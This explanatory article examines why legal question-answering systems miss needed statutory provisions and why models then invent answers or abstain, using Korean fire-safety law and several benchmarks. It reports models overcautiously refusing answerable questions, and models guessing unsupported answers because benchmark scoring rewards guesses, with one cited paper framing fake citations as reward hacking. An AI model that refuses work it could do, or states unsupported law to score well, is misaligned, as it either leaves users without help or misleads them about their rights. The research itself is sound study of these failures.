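# Why language models invent answers when retrieved legal text is incomplete, and when they abstain

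## What is missing when legal context is incomplete, and what should a model do?

A legal question-answering system answers plain-language questions using statutes, regulations or court decisions. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. This is meant to base the answer on the law itself rather than on what the model learned in training, but it works only if the search finds the right law. If a needed provision is missing from the prompt, the model can either report that it is missing or answer without it.

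### How a legal RAG system produces an answer

Before anyone asks a question, developers cut a body of law into short units, often one article or paragraph each, and store them in an index. For each question, a search program scores the units, usually by how closely their wording or meaning resembles the question, and picks the best few. The system copies these into the prompt along with the question and, typically, an instruction to rely on the supplied text. This supplied text, called the *context*, is a tiny part of the law. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) divided 131 Korean statutes and regulations into 4,467 units. When they tested models with an ordinary search, each question came with five of those units, about 0.1 per cent of the total.

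A model can also state many legal rules from its training, without any document in its context. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge* because it is stored in the model's parameters (its numerical weights). It comes with no citation or date, and a sentence drawn from it looks just like one drawn from the supplied statute, so readers cannot tell which source the model used.

*Hallucination* usually means false or unsupported content that a model states as fact, though definitions vary between studies. *Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer because the information is insufficient, ideally while naming what is missing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Their ideal system answers correctly when the context and the model's parametric knowledge together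 contain enough information, and otherwise abstains or asks for more. For legal questions, it helps to distinguish *full context*, which contains every provision the answer needs, from *partial context*, which contains some of them but lacks at least one.

### The windowless floor

In Korean fire-safety law, a search can find the right provision but miss text needed to apply it. The decree on fire-fighting systems classes an above-ground floor as "windowless" when its usable openings add up to no more than one thirtieth of its floor area. Windowless floors need extensive equipment such as sprinklers. The decree leaves the method for measuring floor area to Article 119 of the Building Act's enforcement decree, an arrangement known as *delegation*. That article defines floor area as the horizontal area of a floor, or of part of it, within the centerlines of its walls, columns or similar partitions.

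The example comes from a benchmark by Chae and colleagues, who took it from a real petition to Korea's National Fire Agency. The petitioner had a second floor of 1,015 square metres with an open-air corridor along one side, and asked whether to measure to the outer edge, including the corridor, or to the inner surface of the walls. The agency followed the delegation and answered that the floor should be measured to the centerlines.

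Small differences in measurement can decide whether a floor counts as windowless. Suppose the floor measures 1,015 square metres to the centerlines but 960 to the inner wall surfaces, and its usable openings total 33 square metres (the last two figures are invented). The floor is windowless by the centerline measurement, because 33 is less than one thirtieth of 1,015 (about 33.8), but not by the inner-wall measurement, because one thirtieth of 960 is only 32.

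Chae and colleagues also asked, as a multiple-choice question, which definition of floor area applies to the one-thirtieth test. The options are the outermost dimensions of the building, the area within the centerlines, the usable interior area, the sum of the rooms on the interior plan, and "Cannot be answered with the given information". The right answer is the centerlines when the prompt includes both provisions, but "Cannot be answered" when it includes only the fire decree, because all four ways of measuring are sensible and the decree's wording does not specify which to use.

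### Four kinds of gap

Withholding Article 119 creates the simplest gap, a **missing provision**. The remedy is to fetch it.

A search may instead return a **similar but wrong provision**. For example, Korean law has a separate rule for measuring the "exclusive area" of apartments. The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Calculation of Exclusive Area in Apartment Complexes Must Be Based..."* reported a ruling that this area is measured from the inner line of the exterior wall, not the center line, because measuring from the center line would make the area vary with the wall's thickness. A prompt that combines the fire decree with this apartment rule points to the wrong measurement, even though both are real Korean rules about buildings. Foreign law can mislead in the same way. Sakai City's *無窓階の取扱い*, a Japanese municipal guide to windowless floors, uses the same one-thirtieth share, but also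 requires at least two large openings for floors up to the tenth.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, call such a text near-miss authority. In their main example, an American who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A federal rule sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but the next subparagraph gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" would cite a real rule on the right topic and still be wrong for this person.

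The third kind is an **outdated version**. *건축법시행령일부개정령* (*Korean Architects*, 2005) sets out an amendment to the Building Act decree that changed how balconies count towards floor area. Under the amendment, residential balconies, with or without a planter, counted as their area minus 1.5 metres times the length of the longest outer wall they adjoin. An older copy of Article 119 would have the right number and heading, so a system that followed the fire decree's cross-reference to it would retrieve superseded law. Fire codes have the same problem. A 2022 reform split Korea's National Fire Safety Code into a performance code and a technical code, and Chae and colleagues report that commercial search engines often still rank the old pages first because those pages have gathered more clicks. Models trained on text from before the reform often reproduce the obsolete standards too, so their parametric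 knowledge is a poor check on an outdated search result.

The last kind is **missing facts of the case**, and no amount of searching the law will supply them. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *화재예방, 소방시설 설치ㆍ유지 및 안전관리에 관한 법률 시행령 전부개정령안* (2022), a draft of the revised fire decree, has five conditions that an opening must meet before it counts:

- a circle 50 centimetres across must fit inside it;
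- its lower edge must be within 1.2 metres of the floor;
- it must face a road or an open space that vehicles can enter;
- it must have no bars or other obstacles to escape;
- people must be able to break or open it easily from inside or outside.

A model with every relevant provision in its prompt still cannot say whether a particular floor is windowless unless someone inspects the windows and supplies the facts, and the person asking may not realise that those facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises this problem for people who represent themselves in court. They leave out a fact because they do not know it is relevant, and the model assumes a value for it without saying so. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) gives a similar case from official eligibility decisions, which depend on five statutory requirements. When the researchers withheld the information on one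 requirement, standard models decided anyway.

### Revealed and hidden gaps

The windowless-floor question is a fair test because it has a *revealed* gap, meaning one that is visible in the prompt. The fire decree refers to Article 119, which the prompt does not include. A careful reader could identify the missing text without knowing any Korean building law.

A *hidden* gap leaves no such trace. For example, after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Korea's fire and nuclear regulators agreed that fire equipment for reactors and related facilities should follow the Nuclear Safety Act instead of the fire-safety laws. According to the Ministry of the Interior and Safety, the agreement dates from December 2015, and from May 2016 the exception rested on an administrative guideline. The ministry did not propose adding it to the decree until the 2022 draft, after the operator of the country's nuclear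 plants had asked for a clearer legal basis. Before that, someone could read the definition of a windowless floor, follow the cross-reference to Article 119, and have what looked like a complete chain of rules, because neither provision referred to the guideline.

Close reading of the retrieved text cannot reveal an exception that the search missed. Suppose two legal systems have the same decree, but one also has an exception in another statute. If the search returns only the decree, the prompt is identical in both cases. A model that relies only on the prompt must treat them alike, and if it answers without reservation, it will be wrong in one of them. Distinguishing the cases requires information from outside the prompt, such as a further search, a record of which laws modify which, or the model's own parametric knowledge, which may be wrong.

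Whether a gap is visible also depends on where the developers split the text. Article 2 of the draft fire decree gives the meaning of "floor area" by cross-reference and notes that the same meaning applies from there on. Article 7 requires the fire service's prior consent for certain buildings, including those with a windowless floor that has a floor area of 150 square metres or more, but does not repeat the cross-reference. If the search returns Article 7 alone, "floor area" looks like an everyday phrase that needs no definition. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) calls the general failure "mereological blindness" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), in which a search returns fragments without enough of their governing context to reconstruct their legal meaning.

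### Two errors that one accuracy figure can hide

A system that sometimes receives full context and sometimes partial can make two opposite errors. It can give an *unsupported answer*, a definite answer that the supplied text does not establish, or make a *false abstention*, declining to answer although the supplied text is sufficient. The table shows two imaginary systems on 100 invented questions, half with full context and half with partial context. For simplicity, neither system misreads a full context.

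| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Full context: correct answer | 47 | 28 |
| Full context: false abstention | 3 | 22 |
| Partial context: correct abstention | 23 | 42 |
| Partial context: unsupported answer | 27 | 8 |
| **Accuracy over all 100** | **70%** | **70%** |

Systems A and B both score 70 per cent, but they suit different jobs. System A gives an unsupported answer to 54 per cent of the questions that lack a provision, against 16 per cent for System B. System B refuses 44 per cent of the questions it could have answered, against 6 per cent for System A. The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. With 90 full-context questions and ten partial ones, System A would score about 89 per cent and System B about 59, even if neither behaved any differently. A test with no partial-context questions could not detect unsupported answers of this kind, and *Learning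 When Not to Decide* finds that several well-known legal benchmarks assume there is always enough information to determine the answer.

Real results have the same problem. When Chae and colleagues supplied full context, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B had similar accuracy, at 85.2 and 86.1 per cent. But nearly all of GPT-4o's failures were false abstentions. It abstained on 13.4 per cent of the questions and answered 1.3 per cent wrongly, while Qwen3-32B abstained on 4.5 per cent and answered 9.5 per cent wrongly.

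Whether a false abstention or an invented answer is worse depends on how the model is used. After a false abstention, a lawyer can look up the rule in a few minutes, but a tenant who has no lawyer may be left without help. An invented deadline, though, could make the same tenant lose the case. Under the scoring Taranukhin and Shwartz propose, a response to a high-risk question gets no credit for how it handled missing context if it presents an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law. A response that refuses everything when a narrower answer was available gets limited credit.

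### Unsupported is not the same as false

Suppose a model receives only the fire decree and answers that floor area is measured to the centerlines of the walls. The answer is true, but the benchmark counts it as an error because nothing in the prompt supports it. Such answers are common. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered general-knowledge questions correctly 35 to 62 per cent of the time even when the context was insufficient.

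When the model's answer from memory is true, a user who needs the measurement is better off with it than with an abstention, but the user has no way of knowing when it is true. A model that recalls the centerline rule correctly will, on another question, give a fire standard from before 2022 in the same confident tone and with no source to check. Researchers do not fully agree on how strict to be. The ideal that Joren and colleagues describe allows a model to combine the context with its parametric knowledge. Under Taranukhin and Shwartz's stricter standard, a legal claim that matters to the user needs an authority that exists, applies to the case, is current, has the legal status the system gives it, and supports the claim. That standard seems right for legal advice, since a lawyer or a court will want to see the provision.

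An answer can also be false even when the supplied text supports it. If the prompt contains an outdated copy of Article 119, a model may follow it and count a balcony under a rule that no longer applies. A check that compares the answer with the supplied text would pass this answer. Joren and colleagues explicitly allow for this in their definition of sufficient context, which can include a context that contains an incorrect answer.

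### Answering the part that the text supports

A model can abstain on part of a question and still answer the rest. With only the fire decree in the prompt, a useful response would state that a floor is windowless when its qualifying openings total no more than one thirtieth of its floor area. It would add that the decree leaves the measurement of floor area to Article 119 of the Building Act's enforcement decree, which the supplied texts do not include, so the treatment of the corridor remains open. This response is much more helpful than a bare "cannot be determined", which is also correct, because it gives the user the test and identifies the missing text.

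Taranukhin and Shwartz divide this behaviour into six acts, which a response can combine: answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a missing fact, warning of a foreseeable mistake, correcting a false premise, and abstaining. By default, they use abstaining to mean withholding only the conclusion that lacks support. In a small pilot, they wrote three responses to each of six legal questions: a confident default rule, a broad refusal, and a response limited to what the law supported. They judged the broad refusal inadequate on all six, including the appeal question, where it avoided the wrong 30-day deadline but also withheld the 60-day rule. The confident default rule was adequate only once, when the opponent in the appeal was a private company, so the 30-day deadline was correct. Because the researchers wrote every response themselves, the pilot illustrates the standard but does not measure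 how real systems behave.

The middle course works best for revealed gaps and missing facts, because the model can name what it needs, which it can't do when a gap is hidden. When the context omits a controlling exception, Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend avoiding overbroad claims and flagging the limits of the search. That is sensible, but a warning that some other statute may contain an exception applies to almost any legal answer, so users will soon learn to skip it. Stating which laws the system searched, and as of what date, at least gives them something to check.

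## Why do legal searches miss provisions that an answer needs?

The provision that settles a legal question often has little in common with the question, so a search program may rank the provision too low to retrieve. The petitioner with the open-air corridor asked about a windowless floor, but the rule that answered the question was in a building decree that contains nothing about windowless floors.

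### Matching words and matching meanings

Most legal search systems use keyword search, embedding search, or a mixture of the two. *Keyword search* looks for words that the question and a document share. Its standard formula, BM25, raises a document's score for each word of the question that it contains. Rare words add more than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction keeps long documents from ranking high just because of their length. *Embedding search* compares meanings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system then ranks provisions by how close their embeddings are to the question's, so "landlord" can match "lessor".

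Either method should find the fire decree, because it contains the phrase "windowless floor". Article 119 of the Building Act's enforcement decree is harder to find. It shares the terms "floor area" and "walls" with the question, but so do other building rules, and it covers how to measure areas, heights and numbers of floors. Only the fire decree's cross-reference ties it to the question, and neither method follows that reference.

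Questions about American housing law also share few words with the statutes that answer them. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) paired 6,853 yes-or-no questions with the relevant state statutes and measured the overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.09, compared with 0.27 for a standard set of web-search questions. Even when the search was limited to the right state's statutes, BM25 put at least one relevant statute in its top ten for only 40.8 per cent of questions, and an embedding model, E5-large-v2, did so for 50.6 per cent. The top ten contained every statute linked to the question in only 18.3 and 24.4 per cent of cases respectively, though some of those statutes may not have been necessary.

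The researchers got better results when they had a language model write out the legal issue and the rules likely to govern it, then added that text to the search. BM25's 40.8 per cent rose by about ten points, presumably because the added text contained more of the statutes' vocabulary, while E5-large-v2's result rose by only two points.

### One citation away

Chae and colleagues call the problem in the windowless-floor case the *statutory retrieval gap*. Let $q$ be the question, $d^*$ the document that contains the answer, and $d_{\text{ent}}$ the entry document, whose wording matches the question. A gap exists when

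$$\mathrm{Sim}(q, d^*) < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad d^* \in \mathrm{Neigh}_k(d_{\text{ent}}).$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity score, $\varepsilon$ is the score below which the search fails, and $\mathrm{Neigh}_k(d_{\text{ent}})$ is the set of documents within $k$ citations of the entry document. For the windowless floor, $k$ is 1. Such gaps are common in Korean fire law because it delegates details from an act down through an enforcement decree and an enforcement rule to a technical standard. Questions tend to use the language of the upper levels, but the exact figure is often in the technical standard.

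The definition does not cover hidden gaps, such as the exception for nuclear plants, because they leave no trail of citations to follow.

Chae and colleagues took 876 real questions that the National Fire Agency had answered and tested whether searches found the provisions the agency had cited. *Recall@10* is the share of the needed documents that appear in the top ten results. BM25 reached 23.4 per cent, and BGE-M3, a widely used embedding model, reached 53.8 per cent. Merging the two rankings gave 49.8 per cent, which is worse than BGE-M3 alone. If the researchers averaged recall over questions, as is usual, BGE-M3 found everything needed for at most 54 per cent of them, because finding one of two needed provisions still counts as half a success.

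Legal searches miss some provisions because of how developers prepare the text. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, common RAG systems drop cross-references and governing headings when they split a statute, or keep them as labels that don't affect the ranking. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) reports the best recall on the German Civil Code when the text is split into its own sections or subsections. Grouping provisions by topic did worse, even though it can keep a rule and its exception together. None of the methods compared followed cross-references.

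### Reranking by citation

Chae and colleagues' remedy, *structure-aware reranking* (SAR), uses citations to adjust an embedding search:

1. The embedding search scores every provision, and the top 15 become "seeds".
2. Each seed adds to the score of the provisions it links to. The more links a seed has, the less it adds through each.
3. The program totals these contributions for each provision and shrinks the total if many other provisions cite it, as they often do a statute's first article.
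4. It adds part of the result to the provision's original score and ranks everything again.

For a candidate provision $n$, with $\mathcal{S}$ as the set of seeds, the bonus is

$$B(n) = \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}(n)} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S},\, s \to n} \frac{S_{\text{dense}}(s)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \log(\deg(x) + 1),$$

and the new score is

$$S_{\text{SAR}}(n) = S_{\text{dense}}(n) + \beta \, B(n)\,(1 - S_{\text{dense}}(n)).$$

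$S_{\text{dense}}$ is the original embedding score. For a seed, $\deg$ counts outgoing links among the documents under consideration, while for a candidate, it counts incoming links from the whole collection. The researchers set $\beta$, the weight of the bonus, to 0.3. The final factor, $1 - S_{\text{dense}}(n)$, gives low-scoring documents more of the bonus than high-scoring ones.

In an invented example, the fire decree is a seed with a score of 0.80 and three outgoing links, and Article 119 has a score of 0.40 and 20 incoming links. The seed contributes 0.80 / ln 4, or about 0.58. Dividing that by ln 21, about 3.04, gives Article 119 a bonus of about 0.19. Its new score is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.19 × 0.60, or about 0.43. It now ranks above a provision that scores 0.42 with no bonus, but still below one that scores 0.45. A second seed, with a score of 0.70 and Article 119 as its only link, would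 raise Article 119's score to about 0.49.

The table gives the percentage recall on the 876 questions. Qwen3-Emb-0.6B is another embedding model, and the fine-tuned version of BGE-M3 had extra training on questions about the fire-safety texts.

| Search method | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-Emb-0.6B | 48.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Emb-0.6B with SAR | 53.3 | 73.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 53.8 | 72.8 |
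| BGE-M3 with SAR | 54.7 | 74.6 |
| Fine-tuned BGE-M3 | 57.3 | 75.2 |
| Fine-tuned BGE-M3 with SAR | 58.4 | 76.3 |

For BGE-M3, SAR added less than one point at ten documents, or about eight questions out of 876, and this gain might disappear with another sample of questions. SAR helped the weaker Qwen model more, but fine-tuning helped BGE-M3 more than SAR did. Even with 50 documents retrieved, the best system missed almost a quarter of the needed provisions. The researchers gave the models only five documents when they tested answers.

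The gain is probably small partly because, as in the example, the bonus can't make up the difference when a provision starts far behind. A bigger bonus doesn't solve this, because BGE-M3's recall at ten documents fell slightly below its level without SAR when $\beta$ was 0.5 or more. The citations also often lead to documents that aren't needed. Following them one step from the seeds reached a needed document with a hit rate of 0.156, which is low, though nearly four times the rate for a step to the most similar texts (0.041).

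A blunter method is to add every cited provision without ranking it first. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) does this for the 725 articles of the Japanese Civil Code, which typically expands ten candidates to between 11 and 17. For the windowless floor, this method would fetch Article 119 whatever its score, but the prompt would be longer and contain more irrelevant text. The method also needs a record of links between different laws, which some collections lack. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) maps 58 German codes, but each of its 22,000 cross-references links provisions within a single code. A similar map of Korean law would leave out the link from the fire decree to the building decree.

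### What missed provisions cost

Chae and colleagues also had models write full answers to the fire-safety questions, and used GPT-4o to grade them against the agency's replies. GPT-4o's own answers passed 24.5 per cent of the time with no documents, 44.0 per cent with the five that BGE-M3 ranked highest, and 59.0 per cent with the correct documents. Imperfect retrieval therefore lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 15 percentage points, and that of a smaller Korean model, Exaone 3.5-7.8B, by about 14.

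These pass rates are probably too low. When people checked a set of GPT-4o's answers, they accepted 72 per cent, while the automatic grader accepted only 62 per cent, partly because it penalised correct details missing from the agency's short replies. The differences between conditions are more reliable, since the same grader marked all three. Failing grades don't distinguish invented rules from abstentions.

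Butler and Butler (2026) also concluded, in *Legal RAG Bench*, that many apparent hallucinations begin with a failed search. They tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Their company makes one of the embedding models, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the Korean results.

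Better retrieval helps only to the extent that the model can use the retrieved text. GPT-4o failed 41 per cent of the fire-safety questions even with the right documents. Zheng and colleagues found that the ideal passage raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, by only about 20 per cent. They estimated that a 10 per cent improvement in retrieval could therefore add at most 2 per cent to accuracy.

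### Reading every candidate

Any ranked search has a cut-off, and a needed provision can fall just below it. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which has no such cut-off. STARA splits a legal code into small units and attaches the text that each one depends on: its headings, the definitions of its terms, and the opening or closing words of any list it belongs to. For example, it attaches the definitions in section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code to every provision in Chapter 41 that uses those terms. A broad keyword filter then selects several thousand candidates, and a language model classifies each one as relevant or irrelevant.

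The main test of this approach uses LaborBench, which Hariri and Ho (2025) introduced in *AI for Statutory Simplification*. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months a year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, and Hariri and Ho turned the lawyers' tables into questions. When they tried ordinary RAG with five retrieved sections, the best combination reached 72 per cent accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. Missed sections explained only some of the errors. In 30 outputs they checked by hand, the five sections included the right one 93 per cent of the time, but the answer was correct in only 77 per cent of those cases.

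Afane, Hariri and colleagues then tested STARA and the survey tools of two commercial services on 1,647 yes-or-no questions in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). In the table below, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that matched the department's tables, and recall is the share of "yes" entries in the department's tables that the tool found.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
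| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |

Among the commercial tools, Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions, while Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, for example by treating a law on deducting child support as authority to recover food-stamp debts. The comparison was not quite even, because Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per query and the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other tools received. Daniel Ho, one of STARA's developers, also co-wrote the comparison.

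The reference answers also had gaps. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the department's tables contradicted. The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases. For instance, the tables listed only financial hardship as a ground on which California may waive repayment of benefits, but the statute also allows a waiver when the employer induced the overpayment. Correcting such omissions raises STARA's accuracy to 92 per cent. That figure is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers checked only a sample of those tools' apparent errors. They also did not recheck provisions that both STARA and the department had missed.

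Afane and colleagues suggest that the lawyers, much like search programs, missed provisions because states word the same rule differently and the key language may be in a definition or a cross-reference. STARA's 69 misses have similar causes. Its keyword filter removed some provisions with unusual wording before they reached the model. It also missed the rule on seeking only part-time work in states such as Utah and Oregon, because it searched only statutes and the rule there is in regulations or policy documents.

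### The right article in the wrong version

A search can also find the right article but return its text from the wrong year. The standard French corporate tax rate, in Article 219 of the tax code, was 33⅓ per cent in 2018 and has been 25 per cent since 2022. The article's number stayed the same and its wording barely changed, so neither keywords nor embeddings can reliably tell the versions apart. Many systems store only the current version.

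Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, built a benchmark called FiscalQA Pro from 32,436 versions of French tax articles. Its main test has 209 questions, each about a figure that applied on a particular date. Across eleven models, average accuracy was 3.0 per cent with no documents, 2.7 per cent with the current version of the correct article, and 98.3 per cent with a search that found five likely articles, then looked up the version of each in force on the date in the question.

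The two low scores result largely from the study's design, as the researchers acknowledge. They removed questions that any model had answered correctly from memory in trial runs, and kept only one whose answer still appeared in the current text. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary tax questions get wrong answers. The 98.3 per cent score is better evidence that looking up versions by date works, although 84 per cent of the questions included the article number, which made the search easier.

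*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports smaller gains on 312 German questions, again chosen because the answer depends on which version of the law applies. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The email is valid because an amendment that took effect that January removed the need for a signed letter. On 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome 24 per cent of the time from memory, 63 per cent with web search, and 87 per cent with an embedding search limited to law in force on the relevant date. Even with the embedding search, its reasoning earned full marks only 51 per cent of the time. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so some of the correct answers were probably luck.

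Web search was less dependable for older law. On questions set before the amendment, models using it scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the events took place before late October 2014 than when they were more recent. Prior and colleagues think search engines favour current versions, which is the reverse of the problem with Korea's fire codes.

Both date-aware systems need a date, and the test questions include one. If a tenant asks whether an email is enough but doesn't say when she sent it, the system has to ask for the date or assume one.

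## Why do models fill the gap instead of saying that a provision is missing?

Models fill gaps partly because developers train and grade them in ways that reward a plausible answer over an admission of ignorance. Research on models' internal workings also suggests that whether a model holds back an answer depends partly on how familiar the topic is, and a statute can be familiar even when the relevant provision is missing from the retrieved text. Most of the evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, mathematics and news, so applying it to law is largely inference.

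### Errors begin in pretraining

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant, for example by rewarding good answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

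A model learns that a date follows "was born on", but if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, it has no basis for favouring one date over another. Its best prediction spreads probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. Models make far fewer spelling errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

The researchers prove a general version by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

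$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the model misclassifies as valid or invalid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid responses. The last term, $\delta$, measures *miscalibration*, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to make it small.

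The model gives each possible date for the unknown birthday a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as an error and gets the valid half of the examples wrong, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so with $\delta$ at zero the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent, close to the true 99.7 per cent. The lower bound is much weaker when there are few possible wrong answers. A model that guessed evenly among the four ways of measuring floor area would be wrong 75 per cent of the time, but the formula gives a lower bound of only 33 per cent.

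A pretrained model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should recall a famous statutory rule better than an obscure figure in a technical standard. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about rarer concepts, and names law as a field where rare terms are common.

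Repetition doesn't always help, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, that models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though these tend to be mentioned many times online. They suggest that a neural network stores such details less well than a database does. Models may have the same problem with statutory provisions, which many websites copy and cite.

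The theorem doesn't make invented answers inevitable in a finished product. As Kalai and colleagues note, a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle also teach a model to say when it doesn't know.

### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining never scores higher than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

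Suppose a search returns several fire-safety provisions, but not the one that sets the floor area above which a windowless floor needs the fire service's consent. The model's best guess is 150 square metres, to which it assigns a probability of 30 per cent. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, the guess has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7L$.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Confidence at which guessing breaks even |
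|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

For any confidence $p$, the expected score is $p - (1-p)L$. This is above zero only when $p$ exceeds the threshold

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At 30 per cent confidence, any penalty above about 0.43 makes abstaining the better choice. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

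Real scores show the same effect. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

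Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented information. They add that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails to yield a confident answer. By contrast, the fire-safety benchmark of Chae and colleagues gives credit for correct abstentions.

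### Does the scoring change how models behave?

The arithmetic shows how a test-taker can maximise its score, but it doesn't show that benchmark scoring made today's models guess. OpenAI itself accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes two ways a benchmark can influence models. Developers may use scores to decide which models to release, or they may use the test's questions and scoring in training. For example, when developers train a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a response earns a reward only if it contains the right number, so nothing in that training encourages the model to decline to answer. Fairer leaderboards would change which models developers release, but would affect training only when developers also train on the benchmark.

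Training on human ratings may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and a model trained on their ratings learns to produce them. Raters without legal training would find it especially hard to tell an invented threshold from a real one.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the most direct test of whether incentives affect guessing, reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. The evidence is causal because the researchers varied the reward and observed the change in behaviour. But they rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when uncertain, on datasets that included mathematics problems, which is a different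 skill from recognising that a legal prompt lacks a provision.

A model's behaviour also changes when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

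The same experiment shows how judging models by accuracy alone can discourage a useful fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty.

### Objections to the incentive account

A model may also answer because it can't tell that it lacks the information. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. The distinction affects how far better rewards can help when a provision is missing. If the text reveals the gap, as when the fire decree refers to a missing Article 119, better rewards might teach a model to notice it. If nothing in the text reveals the gap, rewards can't teach the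 model to detect it, although they could make the model more cautious in general.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further, arguing that a model's architecture causes hallucination. It claims that a model has no mechanism for detecting that its answer lacks a basis, so even abstention is just another pattern of words learned from training data. Abstention does seem to be learned, but a learned pattern can still depend on useful information, and the experiments with rewards and stated penalties show that models don't abstain at random. The claim that models have no such mechanism also conflicts with evidence from inside a model, described below.

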